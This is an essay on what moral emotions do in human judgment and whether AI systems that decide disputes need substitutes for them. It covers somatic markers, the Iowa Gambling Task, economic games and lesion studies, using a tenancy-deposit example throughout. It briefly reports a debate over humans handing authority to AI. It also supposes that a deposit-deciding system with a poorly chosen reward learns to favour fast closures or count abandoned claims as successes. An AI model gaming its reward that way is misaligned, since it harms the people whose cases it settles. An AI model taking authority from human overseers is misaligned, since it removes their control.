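# What moral emotions do in human judgment, and whether AI decision-makers need substitutes for them

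## Moral emotions and the question about AI decision-makers

Moral emotions are feelings about right and wrong conduct and about how others fare, such as anger at an injustice, guilt over a harm or compassion for someone in trouble. Anger seems to lead people to confront cheats even when they lose something by doing so, and guilt seems to lead people to make amends without being forced. AI systems have begun to do some of the judging and administering that only people used to do, which raises the question of whether a decision-maker without moral emotions would do this work badly or could do it well by other means.

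The usual starting point is the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition in *The Moral Emotions* (2003), which counts an emotion as moral if it bears on the interests of society, or at least of someone other than the person who feels it. Haidt identifies moral emotions by two marks. People feel them readily even when they have no stake in what happened, as when a newspaper report of an injustice to strangers makes a reader angry. Moral emotions also incline people to act in ways that help others or uphold the social order. Both marks come in degrees, so no sharp line separates moral emotions from others. Anger, for example, can be moral when it responds to an injustice but not when a driver feels it at a red light. Haidt also includes emotions that lead to shaming and vengeance, provided they move people to defend the rules they live by.

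The Cambridge handbook chapter *Moral Emotions* (2025) applies a harder test, whether an emotion's actual consequences benefit the community. Anger and guilt do best. Disgust does poorly because it mostly makes people avoid and exclude others. Compassion is a less certain case. It leads to helping, but researchers have trouble separating it from empathy, and it tends to fade when there are many victims instead of one. This fading is a concern for anyone who wants compassion to guide an office that handles thousands of cases.

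### One case from four sides

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps her £900 deposit, charging her for a carpet stain that he knows was there before she moved in.

The tenant feels resentment, which here means anger at a wrong done to oneself, not necessarily a long-held grudge. It differs from disappointment at losing £900. Haidt describes an 1898 questionnaire in which Stanley Hall asked more than 2,000 people about their experiences of anger. Many described plain frustration, but even those accounts generally included the thought that somebody had acted without justification or right.

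A neighbour who saw the old stain feels indignation, which is anger at a wrong done to someone else. She has lost nothing herself, but she may offer to testify, and she may want more than the return of the money. Haidt and Sabini showed people Hollywood film clips of injustice and asked them to rate alternative endings. Viewers were unsatisfied when the victim forgave and grew as a person. They preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why, and if possible suffered in public.

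If the landlord's conscience works, he feels guilt, which is distress at a wrong he has done, with an urge to make amends. Guilt concerns the act, while shame concerns the whole person and makes people want to hide. Haidt notes that guilt is much stronger and more common in close relationships than in distant ones. A landlord who will never see the tenant again may feel very little guilt, and people need courts for precisely these dealings between near-strangers.

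The judge should feel no resentment, since a judge with a personal stake should withdraw from the case. She may feel indignation at the false charge, and also compassion, which means being moved by someone's suffering and wanting to relieve it. But compassion can incline her toward either party. The tenant, who couldn't afford a new deposit, has been sleeping on a friend's floor, and the landlord fell behind on his mortgage when his wife became ill.

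The philosopher P. F. Strawson coined the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, indignation, guilt, gratitude and similar responses to the good or ill will people show. Compassion differs because it can respond to suffering that nobody caused.

### The parts of an emotion

Psychologists often break an emotion into components. Haidt lists the event that sets it off, a facial expression, a change in the body, a felt experience, and a motivation to act. A slightly different division is more useful for comparing people with machines, and the tenant's anger illustrates it. She appraises the situation, judging that the landlord took her money and had no right to. Her attention and motivation change, so she stops thinking about the new flat, digs out the old photographs and becomes willing to spend a day in court. She expresses the anger in her face and in a sharp letter, from which the landlord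 learns that she will not let the matter drop. She also experiences the anger as a feeling.

Software could supply the appraisal, the motivation and the expression without the feeling. For example, a deposit service could compare the inventories from the start and end of the tenancy, find the stain in both, and class the charge as wrongful. It could then move the case up the queue and pursue the money even when recovery costs more than £900. It could also send the landlord a notice with its finding and the date of the next step. A mechanism like this is a functional substitute, meaning that it does what an emotion does in people, whether or not the software feels anything.

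There are two reasons to doubt that the feeling is dispensable. First, it may be what gives the other parts their force, since a tenant who felt nothing might make the same appraisal and never write the letter. Second, some expressions, most obviously apologies, may work only if the audience believes there is a feeling behind them. The first problem depends on how motivation works in a given kind of agent, and an engineer might find another source of persistence. Better engineering may not solve the second, because it depends on what the audience believes.

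### AI systems that decide cases

An AI decision-maker is a system that settles cases, allocates benefits or burdens, or enforces rules on people or other agents. Few systems yet do this alone. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a tool for two-party disputes argued entirely on paper. The developers trained it on past construction awards. Both parties must opt in, they check the system's summary of their submissions, and a human arbitrator revises and issues the award. The association now also offers the tool for commercial disputes. Take-up was slow at first, and the tool had produced no award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Lawmakers and courts have begun to require human involvement. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line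 Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Hale's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports on a new law that stops employers from leaving discipline and dismissal to AI alone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that an employer who relies primarily on an automated system must have a human corroborate its output.

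A much broader dispute broke out in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. In a 2024 essay he had imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied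 that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Amodei responded by calling it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction works well enough for cars but not for the deposit case, because software could decide who keeps the £900 unaided, and in doing so it would also be governing two people on a small scale.

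The executives argued about agency and legitimacy and said little about feeling. The worry about feeling is closer to an objection Quinn Emanuel reports from sceptics of AI arbitration, who hold that judging a witness's credibility and reaching a truly just outcome require a uniquely human form of judgment.

### The argument from missing emotions

One way to fill in what "uniquely human" means is to point to the moral emotions. The argument then runs as follows.

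1. Fair governance needs certain functions. Someone has to pick out what matters in a case, enforce rules at a cost, make threats and promises that others believe, repair wrongs, and see when a rule should bend.
2. In people, moral emotions perform those functions.
3. An AI decision-maker has no emotions.
4. So an AI decision-maker lacks the functions and cannot govern fairly.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because step 2 describes how people manage these things, while the conclusion needs the stronger claim that only emotion can manage them. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly, which shows how heavily humans depend on it, yet an electric kettle feels nothing and still switches itself off before it boils dry. Evidence that people judge worse when they lose an emotion is likewise only evidence about people.

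A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the kettle guards against one hazard its designer knew about, while pain covers hazards nobody listed. Indignation may likewise respond to wrongs nobody listed, since the neighbour did not need a rule about carpets to see that something was wrong. A substitute that catches only the wrongs its designers foresaw would be a poor one, so the interesting question about any proposed substitute is how well it works in cases they did not foresee.

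Step 3 is also open to dispute, because "has no emotions" can mean two things. It can mean that the system feels nothing, which may well be true but nobody knows how to check. It can also mean that nothing inside the system functions as an emotion. That is doubtful for current language models, since some have functional emotions, meaning that an internal representation of an emotion leads the model to behave like a person who has that emotion, whether or not the model feels anything. The argument must use the same meaning throughout. If it relies on the absence of feeling, step 2 must attribute an emotion's role in human judgment to the felt part of the emotion, which is a good deal harder to show than that the emotion as a whole has that role.

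Haidt describes *Homo economicus*, the perfectly selfish agent of economic theory, as someone who retaliates only when the benefits exceed the costs, has no reaction when good or bad things happen to others, and feels no guilt over a harm that only he knows about. Haidt remarks that psychopaths resemble this agent. He would make a bad judge, but his example doesn't show that a judge needs moral feeling, because he also lacks any concern for other people's interests, and that alone would disqualify him. A deposit service has no personal financial needs. It might feel nothing and still give the tenant's interests their full weight, if its makers managed to build it that way. Whether they could is very uncertain, but that is a different problem from the absence of feeling.

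### What counts as governing fairly

Testing step 1 requires a standard of fair governance that leaves out feelings, because including compassion in the definition of fairness would settle the question in advance. Five criteria are enough. Fair governance is even-handed, so the landlord gets the same treatment whether or not the judge likes him. It is attentive to the particulars of a case, such as a photograph that shows the stain on the day the tenant moved in. It is enforced, so a landlord who loses and then stalls eventually pays. It is open to correction if the photograph turns out to show another flat. And it is answerable to the governed, meaning both parties can demand reasons from someone who must give them and who can face consequences for a bad decision.

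These marks can conflict, and a moral emotion can help with one while harming another. The compassion that makes a judge look closely at one person's circumstances can also make her favour whoever tells the sadder story. Anger helps with enforcement but can ruin even-handedness. Human officials fall short on all five marks, often badly, so a fair assessment compares an AI system with real courts and offices.

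### Four games

Much of the evidence about what moral emotions do comes from laboratory games played for money. Each game has a simple prediction for how *Homo economicus* would play, and researchers study how people depart from it.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split £10 with another. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts £1, because £1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who expects this offers no more. A responder who refuses £1 gives it up to deny the proposer £9, much as the tenant might spend more on her case than she can win.

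The third-party punishment game tests whether people will give up something of their own to penalise someone who wronged another person. In a common version, player A has 100 units and may give some to player B, who has none and no say in the decision. Player C watches and has 50 units, which C can spend to punish A. A loses three units for every unit C spends. C gets nothing back, so a selfish C never spends anything.

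The public goods game is about contributing to something shared. Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, and a player who contributes *c* ends up with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

Each player ends with 32 if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others get 24 each. That player is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Because players get back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, they earn more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. Many versions add a second stage in which players can pay to reduce one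 another's earnings.

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two moves. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more against either move (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes the incentives, because each player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

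All four games record only choices, so experimenters have to infer the feelings behind them. A responder who turns down £1 may be furious or may believe in even splits on principle, and a ten-line program that refuses anything under £3 would make the same choice. To attribute the refusal to anger, an experimenter needs more evidence, such as the player's own report or a treatment that changes the feeling without changing the money offered.

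## How feelings help people weigh options

Researchers can learn what feelings contribute to choices by studying people with diminished feelings, such as patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had been intelligent and successful before the damage. Afterwards they struggled to plan a working day, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and standing through their decisions. Their IQ scores, memory, language and logic were normal, and in the laboratory they could still use what they knew about social life. But they showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them.

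Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the case of EVR, who lost this region on both sides of the brain after a tumour. He did at least as well as other people on reasoning tests, but he couldn't plan ahead or make decisions, especially about his personal life. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient with similar damage who spent about half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested one of them, the patient simply agreed.

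McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that these patients' kind of brain damage often comes from a burst blood vessel and usually cuts connections to other regions in a messy way. One injury could therefore harm emotion and decision-making separately, so the patients' bad choices may not result from feeling too little.

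### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposes that bodily reactions to past outcomes return when a person considers a similar option and help her rule it in or out. He calls these reactions somatic markers.

Suppose a judge accepts an undated photograph of a carpet as evidence and later learns that it shows a different flat. She is mortified and her stomach tightens. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. A year later, a landlord hands her another undated photograph. When she imagines accepting it, the link partly restores that state. Her stomach may really tighten, or her brain may only produce the activity that a tight stomach would cause, which Damasio calls the "as if body loop". Either reaction marks the imagined outcome as bad. It works as an alarm if she notices it, and may bias her choice even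 if she doesn't. It also strengthens attention and working memory, so she keeps the photograph in mind after the landlord moves on.

The judge has dropped the idea of accepting the photograph as it stands, so she can think carefully about the remaining options, such as asking for the original file. Damasio sees emotion as an aid to reasoning. Without markers, he argues, the options would look almost equal and she would have to work through all of them by logic, which is slow and may leave out what experience has taught her.

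An affective signal is a response that marks an option or event as good or bad, before or alongside reasoning. Damasio claims more specifically that this signal comes from the body, or from the brain's representation of the body. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence that people need some kind of affective signal.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests did not pick up the patients' difficulty, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game that would. A player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks, and turns over one card at a time, trying to finish with as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but nobody tells the player so. The amounts below follow the card-by-card schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

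| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250, on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250, on the tenth card | +$250 |

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in the seconds before each choice. Dunn and colleagues summarise the results. In the first study, 44 healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients kept preferring A and B. In a later study, both groups sweated after wins and losses, but only the healthy players began to sweat before choosing, and they sweated more before taking a card from A or B. The researchers then repeated the game, pausing to ask players what they thought was going on. Before healthy players could say which decks were good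 or bad, they seemed to favour the good ones and to sweat when about to choose the bad ones. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

### What the players knew

The Iowa researchers concluded that unconscious markers were guiding people before conscious knowledge could. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said, because the Iowa questions were very open and people often leave tentative ideas out of their answers to such questions. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and say how often it brought a loss and how big the loss was. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most players could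 identify a deck that had done well for them so far. They identified such decks more reliably than they chose them, and nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice.

If players already know that deck A is bad, that knowledge may cause the sweating, and the sweating may do nothing to guide their choices. Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, so they could not check this directly. They also concede that players may be able to report a fact without having based their choice on it.

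Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis was about emotion and did not depend on how much the players knew. Their main evidence came from the patients. Some patients knew which decks were bad, showed no skin response before choosing them, and chose them anyway. If knowledge alone caused the sweating, these patients should have sweated too. Dunn and colleagues see the reply as a partial retreat, since the Iowa group had earlier stressed markers that work before people know anything. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a recent review, still presents the older version, in which emotion precedes explicit knowledge. Maia and McClelland's results damage that part of the hypothesis most. The evidence from the patients is harder to dismiss, but it isn't decisive, because a lesion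 could cut both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to sweating.

The sweating is hard to interpret because the bad decks in the original game also have the biggest swings between winning and losing. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the biggest swings. Players still chose mostly from the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing those. The Iowa group answered that markers can steer people toward a choice as well as away from one. They may be right, but then skin conductance alone cannot show which way a marker is steering, and nobody had identified another bodily measure that could.

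### Why the patients lost

A simpler explanation of the patients' losses is that they had trouble abandoning a deck they had learned to like. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first penalty, so a sensible player starts by liking it and later has to change her mind. Changing a response when its payoff changes is called reversal learning, and patients with this kind of damage are often bad at it. In one experiment, Rolls and colleagues taught patients to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone, then swapped the rule. The patients could report that the rule had changed, but they kept touching the old pattern.

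Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. This result is hard to reconcile with Damasio's theory, because a player without markers should have trouble however the cards are ordered.

Bechara and colleagues answered that people need a signal to stop doing what used to work, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also pointed out that patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, and that damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. A signal could take that route without passing through the body or a simulation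 of it. They claim that no result so far requires somatic markers, not that they have disproved them.

Studies of people whose bodies send less feedback to the brain also count against the hypothesis. Dunn and colleagues describe six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that control sweating and heart rate stop working. These patients played better than healthy people, and patients with spinal cords severed at the neck played normally. Defenders can reply that other bodily signals still reached the brain, or that the as-if loop took over, but Dunn and colleagues object that no experiment could realistically block every route at once. If the brain can do just as well by simulating the body, the real body is not essential to the explanation.

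The evidence still supports the more modest claim that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps people use what they know about their options to choose between them, and that knowledge alone doesn't guarantee a good choice. It does not settle whether this requires feelings. Feelings also don't always help. Dunn and colleagues mention an investment game in which patients with damage to this region earned more than healthy players, who were too influenced by their previous wins and losses.

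### A learned value

Reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards, offers a way to describe the surviving function without mentioning feelings. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the basic rule, which one can write as

V ← V + α(r − V).

V is the learner's current estimate of an option's value, and r is the result the learner gets. The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive when the result is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The rule is also biologically plausible, because the short bursts of activity in some of the brain's dopamine neurons behave like prediction errors.

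Suppose a player draws the first five cards from deck A, which is bad, and from deck C, which is good. Both estimates start at 0, and α is 0.2.

| Draw | Result from A | V for A | Result from C | V for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | 20.0 | +50 | 10.0 |
| 2 | +100 | 36.0 | +50 | 18.0 |
| 3 | −50 | 18.8 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 4 | +100 | 35.0 | +50 | 21.5 |
| 5 | −200 | −12.0 | 0 | 17.2 |

On the fifth draw from A, for example, the new estimate is 35.0 + 0.2 × (−200 − 35.0) = −12.0. The bad deck still looks better after four draws, but the fifth reverses the order. V sums up the learner's experience, so the learner does not need to remember individual cards or work out an average. V acts as an affective signal because it marks each deck as good or bad before the learner starts to reason about it.

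The learning rate may also explain what goes wrong in the patients. On deck B, a learner with α = 0.9 gives the latest result almost all the weight. Eight wins bring V to about 100, and the $1,250 penalty on the ninth card takes it down to −1,025. Two more cards that pay $100 bring it back to about 89. With α = 0.2, V falls only to −163, but after the same two wins it is still −69. Bechara and colleagues cite modelling work in which the patients' choices depended more on the most recent outcome than on the whole history, which would explain why they return to bad decks so soon.

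Dunn and colleagues note that the Iowa laboratory itself later modelled the card game with a reinforcement learning algorithm, without mentioning somatic markers. Damasio's supporters could say that the algorithm describes how markers work. If so, a machine that computes V has the useful part of the marker, whether or not it has a body or feels anything.

### What the value measures

Trained AI systems contain learned evaluations of this general kind. A game-playing program estimates how good each position is, and developers often train language models with a second model that scores their answers. So an AI decision-maker need not be like EVR, to whom every option looked much the same. It is less certain that its evaluations will reflect what matters morally.

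In the card game, r is the player's own money, so even if Damasio were right, the game would show only that feelings help people look after their own interests. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012) report in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* that the same patients also judge some moral dilemmas unusually and sweat less before endorsing harm, but that evidence is separate from the card game. The update rule works equally well when r is a gain or loss to somebody else. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge describe experiments in which people learned by trial and error which actions rewarded others or spared them harm, and other researchers have applied prediction errors to the emotions that lead people to punish.

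What the deposit service learns depends on what its makers choose as the reward, r. If r is the number of cases closed per hour, the service will learn to favour whichever ruling ends a case fastest. If r falls only when someone appeals, a tenant who is wrongly refused her £900 and gives up will count as a success. A better r might come from experienced judges who re-examine a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about. Human judges also rarely hear from people who give up, but they bring reactions to unfairness from the rest of their lives. A language model similarly has evaluations it picked up from human writing, and developers have to test how good those evaluations are.

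The patients could say that a deck had turned bad and still choose it, which suggests one such test. An AI system could fail similarly if a change in tenancy law reached the documents it reads but not the evaluations that drive its rulings, particularly if its weights stay fixed while it is in service. Asking the system to explain the new law would not reveal this failure. Testers would have to give it cases that should have different outcomes under the old and new laws, and check its rulings.

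### Choosing which facts to consider

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gives feelings a more basic role than weighing options. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he argues that logic cannot determine which facts to reason about. Any situation involves countless facts, almost all of them irrelevant. In the deposit case, these include the weather on moving day, the colour of the front door and the landlord's middle name. A judge who had to examine each fact to dismiss it would never finish. De Sousa argues that emotions make some things salient and push others into the background, so that a person starts with a manageable set. Fear directs attention to exits, for example, and indignation to whoever did the wrong. Damasio's markers would also help direct attention. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes them as signals that a particular decision needs attention,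 as well as guides to the options.

De Sousa is right that reasoning needs something else to select its starting materials, but it doesn't follow that this must be an emotion. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had far more possible continuations than it could examine. One of its neural networks picked out a few promising moves and another estimated how good the resulting positions were, so its search could skip nearly everything else. Hardly anyone thinks AlphaGo felt anything, yet this process is close to the sequence Damasio describes, in which a quick, learned step narrows the options before careful analysis.

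A defender of de Sousa can object that Go is too easy a test. Every fact about a Go position is on the board, and those facts matter only insofar as they affect who wins. In a deposit dispute, the decisive fact may be one that nobody thought to list, such as a reflection in a window that dates a photograph. Language models are a better test because they can pick out a telling detail from a long, messy file without being told what to look for. They are still an imperfect one, since some of them have functional emotions, which might influence the details they pick out. Together, Go programs and language models make it doubtful that selecting relevant facts requires a feeling, though it might still require something that functions like an emotion.

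Emotion can also mislead a judge about which facts are relevant, as when compassion leads the judge to favour the person with the sadder story. A system that learned what is relevant from past rulings could copy such distortions, but its makers could look for them by changing legally irrelevant details in a case file and checking whether the ruling changes.

### When to stop deliberating

Damasio's patient with the two appointment dates easily found relevant considerations, but he couldn't tell that the choice no longer deserved his time. It is easy to give a computer a fixed time limit, but the computer would then spend as long on a dispute over a lost key as on an eviction. A better rule is to continue only while further inquiry is likely to be worth the time and resources it takes.

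Suppose the deposit service is 97 per cent sure that the tenant made the stain, and that a £60 inspection would settle the matter. If the service rules for the landlord now, there is a 3 per cent chance that it wrongly takes £900 from the tenant, an expected loss of £27. That is less than £60, so it should rule without an inspection. But the tenant is short of money. If that makes losing £900 three times as bad for her as the sum suggests, the expected loss is equivalent to £81, and the service should order the inspection. Software can easily do this calculation, but choosing the multiplier is hard, and a landlord who is behind on his mortgage could reasonably ask for one too.

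## Whether judging right and wrong requires feeling

Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether people need feelings to tell right from wrong. Sentimentalists think they do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason discovers facts but cannot by itself move anyone to act. Morality does move people, so he traced it to feelings of approval and disapproval. He wrote that someone can examine a murder from every side and find no wrongness in it until he notices his own disapproval. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith proposed correcting for bias by asking what an impartial, well-informed spectator would feel. On this view, a judge who plays tennis with a landlord in a case before him should ask how such a spectator would feel about the landlord's conduct.

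Present-day sentimentalists disagree about the role of feeling in moral judgment. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that to believe an act is wrong is to be disposed to feel guilty about doing it and angry at others who do it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks moral judgment combines a body of rules with feelings that make some of those rules seem more serious than etiquette. Haidt argues that people usually reach a verdict by quick, emotional intuition and look for reasons afterwards. One of his examples is an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people insist that this is wrong even after they run out of reasons.

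Rationalists give reason the main role. Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), imagined a man whose own sorrows have left him unmoved by other people's troubles, but who still helps them because he sees that he ought to. Kant thought this man's help had a moral worth that help from mere sympathy lacks. Joshua May defends a modern rationalism in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that moral judgment is mostly inference, much of it fast and unconscious, about what people intended, what they caused and which rules apply. If he is right, the quick verdicts Haidt describes may come from quick reasoning, so their speed is not evidence that emotion produced them.

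The two camps are often arguing about different claims, because "morality needs emotion" can mean at least three things. The first is that emotion causes moral judgments, so the neighbour thinks the landlord's charge is wrong because it makes her angry, not the other way round. The second is that people need emotion to acquire moral concepts, so someone who had never felt such emotions could not learn the difference between "wrong" and "against the rules". The third is that people need emotion to act on their judgments, so a neighbour who felt no anger might think the charge wrong but do nothing about it. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

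### Disgust and harsher verdicts

If emotion causes moral judgment, giving people an irrelevant emotion might change their verdicts. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested this in 2005 by hypnotising people to feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word. Participants judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. One story described a student council member who tried to choose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Some participants condemned him even though he had done nothing wrong, and one explained that he seemed to be "up to something".

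Other researchers reported similar effects from dirty desks, foul smells and bitter drinks. Reviewers took the idea seriously. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, for example, cites work suggesting that an emotion from an outside source changes what people find morally acceptable.

The disgust results have not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled about fifty experiments in 2015 and found an average effect of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which shrank to about nothing when they corrected for unpublished failures. Tastes and smells produced somewhat larger effects than other methods. But in 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that they had repeated the bitter-drink experiment in eleven laboratories, with more than 1,100 participants, and found almost no effect.

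Sentimentalists lost some of their most striking evidence here, but that doesn't refute their theory. Smith's spectator responds to what the landlord did, and the theory doesn't require a bad smell to change that response. However, an experimenter can't easily make someone indignant at the landlord without giving her information that is also a reason to condemn him. Studying people with diminished emotions is one way around this problem.

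### Patients and sacrificial dilemmas

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the same region as in the card-game studies. They compared these patients with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. A clinician who didn't know the hypothesis rated the six patients' empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, and found all three severely impaired in five of them.

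The patients and both comparison groups read 50 short scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The patients answered like everyone else on the non-moral scenarios, the impersonal ones, and eight personal ones that healthy people found easy. For instance, all six patients refused to abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. On the 13 hard personal scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, the odds that a patient would agree to the harmful act were about five times the odds for either comparison group.

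Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew two rules, one against harming people and one for saving as many as possible. Knowing the rules was enough when both supported the same answer. When the rules conflicted, healthy people's strong aversion to the act usually decided their answer, but the patients lacked that aversion.

This is decent evidence that emotion influences some moral judgments, but it is also evidence that emotion doesn't produce all of them, because the patients gave normal answers to 37 of the 50 scenarios. The wording is also a problem, because each question took the form "Would you … in order to …?", which asks what a person would do. A patient could say yes to smothering the baby while believing it would be wrong.

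### Patients playing for money

In real games, similar patients treat other people less well. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, had six patients play the ultimatum game and two others. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. The researchers fitted the choices with an economic model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. The standard version, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, gives a player who gets *x* while the other gets *y* a utility of

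U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α measures how much the player minds having less than the other, which economists call envy, and β measures how much she minds having more, which they call guilt. A dictator who keeps all of £10 gets 10 − 10β, and one who splits it evenly gets 5, so she prefers the even split only if β is above 0.5. Real players often choose an amount between these two options. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) puts the typical gift at about a fifth of the money.

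The patients gave away less than other people and returned less to those who had trusted them. In the model, this corresponds to a low β, the measure of sensitivity to guilt. Yet the patients had normal expectations of what other players would do. This supports the claim that people need emotion to act on what they know. However, β is estimated from choices, so a player who feels guilty but keeps the money anyway also has a low β.

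In the ultimatum game, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage rejected low offers more often than the comparison groups did, although people who feel less might be expected to take the money. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) reported this result in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*. Patients received offers from 22 proposers who were dividing $10, and their rejection rates were higher for offers of $3, $2 and $1. Koenigs and Tranel attributed this to poor control of anger. In the dilemma paper, Koenigs and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings by proposing that such patients have little feeling for others but anger easily when provoked. Clinicians do observe both traits, but a theory that can explain one experiment by too little emotion and the next by too much needs separate evidence of what the patients felt.

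In *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino studied seven patients with this damage as they played the ultimatum game. The patients rejected more low offers than other players when the offers appeared on a screen as money to be paid later. When the proposer handed them the cash in an envelope, they accepted about as often as anyone else. They rated their anger no higher than other players did. Unlike healthy players, the five patients whose skin conductance was measured sweated no more at unfair offers than at fair ones. The patients seem to have rejected low offers because a promise of €2 had little appeal, not because they were unusually angry.

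The same experiment included a computer that made offers at random. Healthy players were more willing to take a low offer from the computer than from a person. The patients, like everyone else, said the computer's offers made them less angry, but they rejected those offers as often as they rejected a person's. Their reported feelings were normal but did not guide their choices, much as some card players knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

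Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, give a single explanation for both the dilemma judgments and the rejected offers. They propose that this region first gives an option its emotional meaning by checking it against moral principles, then revises that meaning in light of the person's goals. Damage would remove the horror of smothering the baby and leave a responder unable to revise her initial annoyance at a low offer. However, the weak skin responses in Moretti and colleagues' patients are hard to reconcile with excess annoyance.

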